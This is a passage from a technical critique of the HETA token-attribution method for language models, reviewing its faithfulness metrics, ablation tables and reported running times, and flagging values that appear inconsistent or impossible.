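The main faithfulness metrics are Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which partly erase each token's embedding according to its score. The table gives Soft-NC (higher is better) for HETA and for the best other method in each setting.

| Model | LongRA: HETA | LongRA: best other | TellMeWhy: HETA | TellMeWhy: best other | WikiBio: HETA | WikiBio: best other |
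|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.1 | 2.05 | 9.0 | 1.82 | 3.90 | 1.85 |
| GPT-J 6B | 10.3 | 2.05 | 9.2 | 1.89 | 3.80 | 1.91 |
| Phi-3 14B | 10.8 | 2.15 | 9.5 | 1.82 | 4.20 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.9 | 1.55 | 8.6 | 1.28 | 3.70 | 1.15 |

HETA's Soft-NC score is about five to seven times that of the next best method on LongRA and TellMeWhy, and two to three times on WikiBio. Its Soft-NS scores range from 2.04 to 2.60, while no other method exceeds 1.20.

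Pramanik and colleagues also measured AOPC on GPT-J's LongRA prompts by deleting tokens outright. HETA scored 0.60, GiLOT (another method for generative models) 0.59, ReAGent 0.57 and Integrated Gradients 0.52. They report only that the standard deviation over three runs is below 0.04, so HETA's lead of 0.01 may be noise. A deletion test also favours HETA for a reason unrelated to curvature, because HETA's score already includes the measured effect of masking each token. This test lacks the natural comparison, a score based on masking alone.

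Two other columns in the same comparison are hard to interpret. One is the area under the probability curve as the highest-ranked tokens are deleted first. Higher values are marked as better, but a good ranking makes the probability fall sooner, which gives a smaller area. The other is the gap between this curve and the curve for deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first. Integrated Gradients scores 40.8 on the first curve and 43.2 on the second, so the gap should be negative, but the reported gap is 0.35.

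Some of the baseline results look like copying errors. Four methods (fAML, Progressive Inference, SEA-CoT and ReAGent) have identical values for all six Soft scores on Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, although the models differ in size and training. On Llama, attention rollout has a Soft-NC of −1.48 on all three datasets, and Integrated Gradients has 0.13 on all three.

Pramanik and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature and other decoding settings. HETA's metrics changed by less than 1%, and those of the other methods by about 2 to 5%. But these settings do not affect Integrated Gradients or attention rollout when the prompt and target are fixed. The changes must have come from different generated targets or from randomness in the metrics, so the test provides little evidence about how stable the attribution methods themselves are.

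### What the Hessian term adds

The next table shows HETA's results with some of its parts removed. The Soft-NC column is for GPT-J, and the other columns come from the stress tests, which used Phi-3 by default. Sensitivity is the average standard deviation of a token's score when noise is added to the embeddings. Robustness is the rank correlation between the scores for a sentence and those for its active or passive rephrasing. F1 measures agreement with the automatic labels.

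| Version | Soft-NC | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Robustness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 9.78 | 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gate only | 3.12 | 0.031 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Hessian only | 2.89 | 0.087 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| KL only | 2.23 | 0.022 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Hessian and KL, no gate | 4.31 | 0.049 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Hessian and KL, equal gates | 3.89 | 0.038 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Curvature gives the least stable scores and the worst agreement with the labels when used without the KL term, but it appears to help when combined with the other parts. The KL-only and Hessian-only rows match the results of a separate test that set one of the weights β and γ to zero but kept the gate, so "KL only" probably means the gate times the KL divergence. If so, adding curvature raises robustness from 0.70 to 0.91 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.89, but slightly worsens sensitivity, from 0.022 to 0.025. Pramanik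 and colleagues write that dropping the Hessian notably increases sensitivity, but their KL-only result contradicts this.

The last two rows of the table should have the same robustness and F1, but robustness differs by 0.07 and F1 by 0.05. Both measures depend only on the ranking of the scores, and giving every token the same gate multiplies all the scores by one number, which cannot change their ranking. The paper describes full HETA's Soft-NC of 9.78 as GPT-J's average across datasets, but the three GPT-J values in the main results average 7.77.

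In a further test, the researchers removed one part of HETA at a time and averaged the results over all four models. For Causal Pass@5, they copied internal value vectors from a prompt containing the evidence into a matched distractor prompt, then checked whether any of the five highest-scoring tokens belonged to the evidence. For Counterfactual AOPC, they replaced the answer with a plausible alternative and then deleted tokens in order of score. Span F1 measures agreement with the labelled evidence.

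| | Causal Pass@5 | Counterfactual AOPC | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Without Hessian | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Without KL | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Without gate | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| ReAGent | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Removing the Hessian hurts HETA's results less than removing either of the other parts, and the remaining score needs only forward passes. That score beats ReAGent on all three measures and keeps about half of full HETA's lead over it. The Hessian would account for the other half, which is a worthwhile gain if the figures are reliable. No one has tested whether masking pairs of tokens would gain more for the same amount of computation.

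HETA also scored better with the Hessian term than with squared gradients, which need only first derivatives. When Pramanik and colleagues made this substitution on GPT-J, AOPC fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and F1 from 0.89 to 0.81, while the running time fell from 455 to 240 seconds per 1,000 prompts. Squared gradients reproduce the part of the softmax curvature that ranks tokens as the gradient norm does, so this suggests the rest of the Hessian carries useful information. But the substitution also changes the size of the term relative to the KL divergence, and equal weights may suit one version better than the other.

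HETA's rankings also correlated with the effects of patching tokens' internal contributions, at 0.78 on GPT-J compared with 0.41 for plain gradients. Removing the gate lowered HETA's correlation to 0.53. The test did not include a version without the Hessian, so it does not isolate the effect of curvature.

### How a Soft score can be negative

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduced Soft-NC and Soft-NS, softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Deleting whole tokens can produce unnatural inputs, and a test that deletes only the top-ranked tokens doesn't account for the size of their scores.

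Each token needs a score s between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, each coordinate of its embedding survives with probability s and otherwise becomes zero. For Soft-NC, each coordinate survives with probability 1 − s, so high-scoring tokens lose the most. Let D be the resulting drop in the predicted class's probability, counted as zero if the probability rises, and let D₀ be the drop when every embedding is zero. Then

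Soft-NC = D/D₀

Soft-NS = 1 − D/D₀

where each formula uses the drop from its own kind of masking. For language models, Zhao and Shan replaced the drop with the Hellinger distance between the two next-token distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1, and set any negative Soft-NS to zero.

Neither score can then be negative, but the HETA results include negative values, such as −1.48 for attention rollout. This is probably because Zhao and Shan report the logarithm of the ratio of each method's score to the score for random attributions. Zero would then mean no better than random, and −1.48 would mean about a quarter of the random score, assuming natural logarithms.

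On the same logarithmic scale, HETA's 10.3 on LongRA corresponds to about 30,000 times the random score. The Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, so random attributions would have to change the prediction by less than 0.00004 on a typical prompt. This is implausible because random scores erase about half of the input. If the published values are not logarithms, the negative Soft-NC scores are impossible. Both readings give reason to doubt the fivefold lead.

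### Why higher average scores help

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) identified a bias in the metrics. The average of a method's attribution scores determines how much of the input the masking keeps. A method with higher scores keeps more of the input in the Soft-NS test and removes more of it in the Soft-NC test, and both tend to improve its result.

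In the extreme case, a method that gives every token a score of 1 gets a perfect result of 1 on both tests, even though its scores contain no information about which tokens mattered. This happens because the Soft-NS test then changes nothing, while the Soft-NC test sets every embedding to zero.

Huang and Chan found the bias in practice with Llama 3.1 8B on IMDb film reviews. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting token representations to zero.

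| | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Input x Gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores kept the most words and came second on Soft-NS. Converted to logarithms relative to random, the results for the uninformative method that scores every token 1 would be 2.0 on Soft-NS and 5.3 on Soft-NC. Both are higher than any competitor's score in the HETA tables, and the Soft-NS value is close to HETA's own. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it shows how much high average token scores alone can raise the results.

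Huang and Chan correct the bias by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. All methods then keep the same expected share of the input. They repeat the test for π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected metrics π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS.

For example, suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The first keeps half the input on average and the second a quarter. With π = 0.5, the first pair stays the same and the second becomes about 0.65 and 0.35. Both methods now keep the same amount, but their scores, which were proportional before, differ in contrast. The correction therefore equalizes how much input the methods keep, but the result can still depend on how each method scales its scores.

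On the IMDb reviews, random scores ranked second on Soft-NS but last on the corrected metric, π-Soft-NS. They also had the lowest average π-Soft-NS across five datasets on both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with ReAGent second lowest. π-Soft-NC separated the methods less clearly, and random scores beat several of them. According to Huang and Chan, most methods outperformed random scores only when π was above about 0.5.

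They did not test HETA, so its corrected scores are unknown. How much the bias affects HETA depends on how its scores are rescaled, which the formula doesn't specify. The gates sum to 1, but the curvature term has no upper limit, so the scores need rescaling to between 0 and 1 before they can serve as probabilities. Dividing every score by the largest, for instance, could give a very different average from capping all large scores at 1, even when both start from the same ranking.

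### DSA values above the maximum

Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA) measures whether a method assigns importance to the science passage rather than the story in the 2,000-item dataset. After the method's scores are scaled to sum to 1, DSA is the total score of the relevant tokens in the science passage minus the total of those in the story. In the main text, the relevant tokens are those the method selects as important, and in the appendix they are those the two language models marked.

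With either definition, DSA must lie between −1 and 1, and it reaches 1 only if all the credit goes to the relevant tokens. The published values for HETA and ReAGent are all above 1. HETA scores 4.80 on GPT-J, 5.10 on Llama, 4.25 on Phi-3 and 4.65 on Qwen2.5, and ReAGent scores between 3.35 and 3.78. Pramanik and colleagues gave the same values in an earlier draft. A missing scale factor or unnormalized scores could explain them. A scale factor common to all methods would preserve their ranking, but without normalization a method could rank higher just by producing larger numbers.

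The ablation results are also a problem. If full HETA and its Hessian-only and KL-only versions all use the same gate, HETA's normalized scores for a single prompt are a weighted average of the other two versions' normalized scores. By the appendix's definition, its DSA for that prompt must then lie between theirs. Yet across all prompts, full HETA's DSA averages 4.70, compared with 2.97 for the Hessian-only version and 2.74 for the KL-only version. This is possible only if the weighting keeps shifting toward whichever term does better on each prompt. If the two partial versions had no gate, they should be compared with the ungated combination, but that scores 1.68, lower than both.

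*The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, measures something similar with a needle-in-a-haystack test that needs no labels from a language model. They hid a password in irrelevant text and asked Llama 2 7B for it. The password was invented, so the model could not know it from training. Their metric is the share of the total score that falls on the instructions, the password sentence and the question, which cannot exceed 1. Existing methods gave more than half of the score to irrelevant text even in the shortest prompts, and that fraction grew with prompt length. The paper did not test HETA, although this would be a good test of HETA's claim to ignore distracting text.

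### Reported running time and memory

Pramanik and colleagues measured five versions of HETA on a single 80 GB A100. They used 1,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens for GPT-J and 500 prompts of 2,048 tokens for Llama.

| Version | GPT-J AOPC | GPT-J time | GPT-J memory | Llama 70B AOPC | Llama 70B time | Llama 70B memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.61 | 455 s | 53.2 GB | 0.60 | 1,180 s | 74.5 GB |
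| Rank 64 | 0.59 | 330 s | 41.6 GB | 0.58 | 860 s | 61.3 GB |
| Four layers | 0.57 | 305 s | 39.9 GB | – | – | – |
| 512-token windows | 0.55 | 295 s | 34.1 GB | 0.56 | 720 s | 55.8 GB |
| Rank 64 with windows | 0.58 | 245 s | 31.7 GB | 0.57 | 620 s | 49.7 GB |

All the Llama versions compute curvature only in the last six layers. On these figures, the recommended combination of rank 64 and windows takes about half as long as the full method, and its AOPC is 0.03 lower. It also scores slightly higher than windows alone, although it approximates the Hessian more coarsely. The differences are within the reported variation between runs, so they don't show that a more accurate Hessian gives a better ranking.

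The Llama model's weights alone take up about 140 GB in 16-bit numbers, nearly twice what the GPU holds. Huang and Chan also ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama on one 80 GB A100, but they compressed the weights to 4 bits each, about 35 GB in total. HETA's runs would need similar compression or weights stored partly outside the GPU. Phi-3's full run used 47.0 GB, less than GPT-J's 53.2 GB, although Phi-3 has more than twice as many parameters. Different numerical precisions could explain this.

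### Times that do not fit the algorithm

For 1,000 GPT-J prompts, the full method took 455 seconds and the rank-64 version took 330 seconds, whether the prompts had 512 or 1,024 tokens. The work should grow fourfold when the prompt length doubles, because there are twice as many tokens to mask and each pass is twice as long. At 2,048 tokens, the full method should do 16 times as much work as at 512 and take about 7,300 seconds at the same speed, but the reported times in two separate tests are 1,230 and 1,280 seconds.

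Even at 512 tokens, 455 seconds is too short. One GPT-J forward pass over such a prompt takes about 0.02 seconds at the A100's peak 16-bit speed. These are the minimum times for 1,000 prompts:

| | Time at peak speed |
|---|---|
| One masked pass per token | 10,000 s |
| The same, reusing results from before the masked token | 5,000 s |
| One Hessian-vector product per token | 20,000 s |
| Reported time for full HETA | 455 s |

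The reported time is enough for about 23 forward passes per prompt, but the masking term alone needs 512. Skipping tangents known to be zero could save about half the work for the Hessian-vector products, but the total would still be about 15,000 seconds, 33 times the reported figure. Batching prompts helps a program approach peak speed but does not reduce the number of operations.

For Llama the mismatch is larger. The reported 1,180 seconds for 500 prompts is 2.4 seconds per prompt, enough for two or three forward passes over 2,048 tokens. Masking each token in turn takes 2,048 passes. At peak speed, this would take about half an hour per prompt and 11 days for all 500, or about half as long if the program reused earlier results. Restricting the curvature to six layers does not shorten these passes.

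The saving from the low-rank version is also puzzling. This version needs fewer products than the full method only if the full method uses more than 128 probes per token. With that many probes, the full method would take at least a month for 1,000 prompts on GPT-J. A single rank-64 approximation of the whole Hessian would need far fewer products, but it would still take about 5,000 seconds before any masking, while the reported time is 330 seconds.

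The optional Fisher version could reduce the curvature calculation to a few backward passes, but it would leave the masking unchanged. Shorter prompts could explain more. At 40 tokens, close to the average in the original datasets, masking every token and computing one product per token would take about 190 seconds at peak speed for 1,000 GPT-J prompts, which could fit within 455 seconds. If 512 and 1,024 were only maximum lengths, short prompts would also explain why their times are identical. They would not explain why 512-token windows save a third of the time, because a 40-token prompt fits into one window.

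Pramanik and colleagues say that all runs used PyTorch with fused attention, but PyTorch's fused kernels, as described earlier, do not support exact Hessian-vector products. Using plain attention or finite differences instead would have added to the running time. They describe a code release with scripts that reproduce every table. Running these scripts while counting forward passes and Hessian-vector products would show whether the timed program carried out the published algorithm.

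### The claimed 1.4-fold overhead

Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA takes about 1.4 times as long as gradient-based or purely perturbation-based methods. By operation count, the figure for gradient-based methods is far too low. At 512 tokens, HETA needs at least 512 masked passes and 512 Hessian-vector products, which together take about 770 times as much arithmetic as one gradient and 15 times as much as Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. The savings described above would halve these ratios.

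Even with a single probe per token, HETA takes about three times as much arithmetic as masking each token once. The claimed overhead of 1.4 is possible only against a perturbation method that uses many more passes than that. The table accompanying the claim includes no attribution method other than versions of HETA. In it, HETA's 455 seconds is 1.4 times the 330 seconds of the rank-64 version and 1.9 times the 240 seconds of the squared-gradient version.

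Measured times for other methods also make the claim implausible. Huang and Chan timed attributions for Llama 3.1 8B on IMDb reviews. A plain gradient took 0.63 seconds per review, Integrated Gradients with 16 steps took 6.45, and ReAGent took 17.5. Value Zeroing, which needs many forward passes, as HETA's masking term does, took 45.2 seconds, 72 times as long as the gradient. HETA's reported 0.455 seconds per prompt would make it faster than the plain gradient. The two teams used different GPUs and software, but hardware alone is unlikely to offset hundreds of additional passes.
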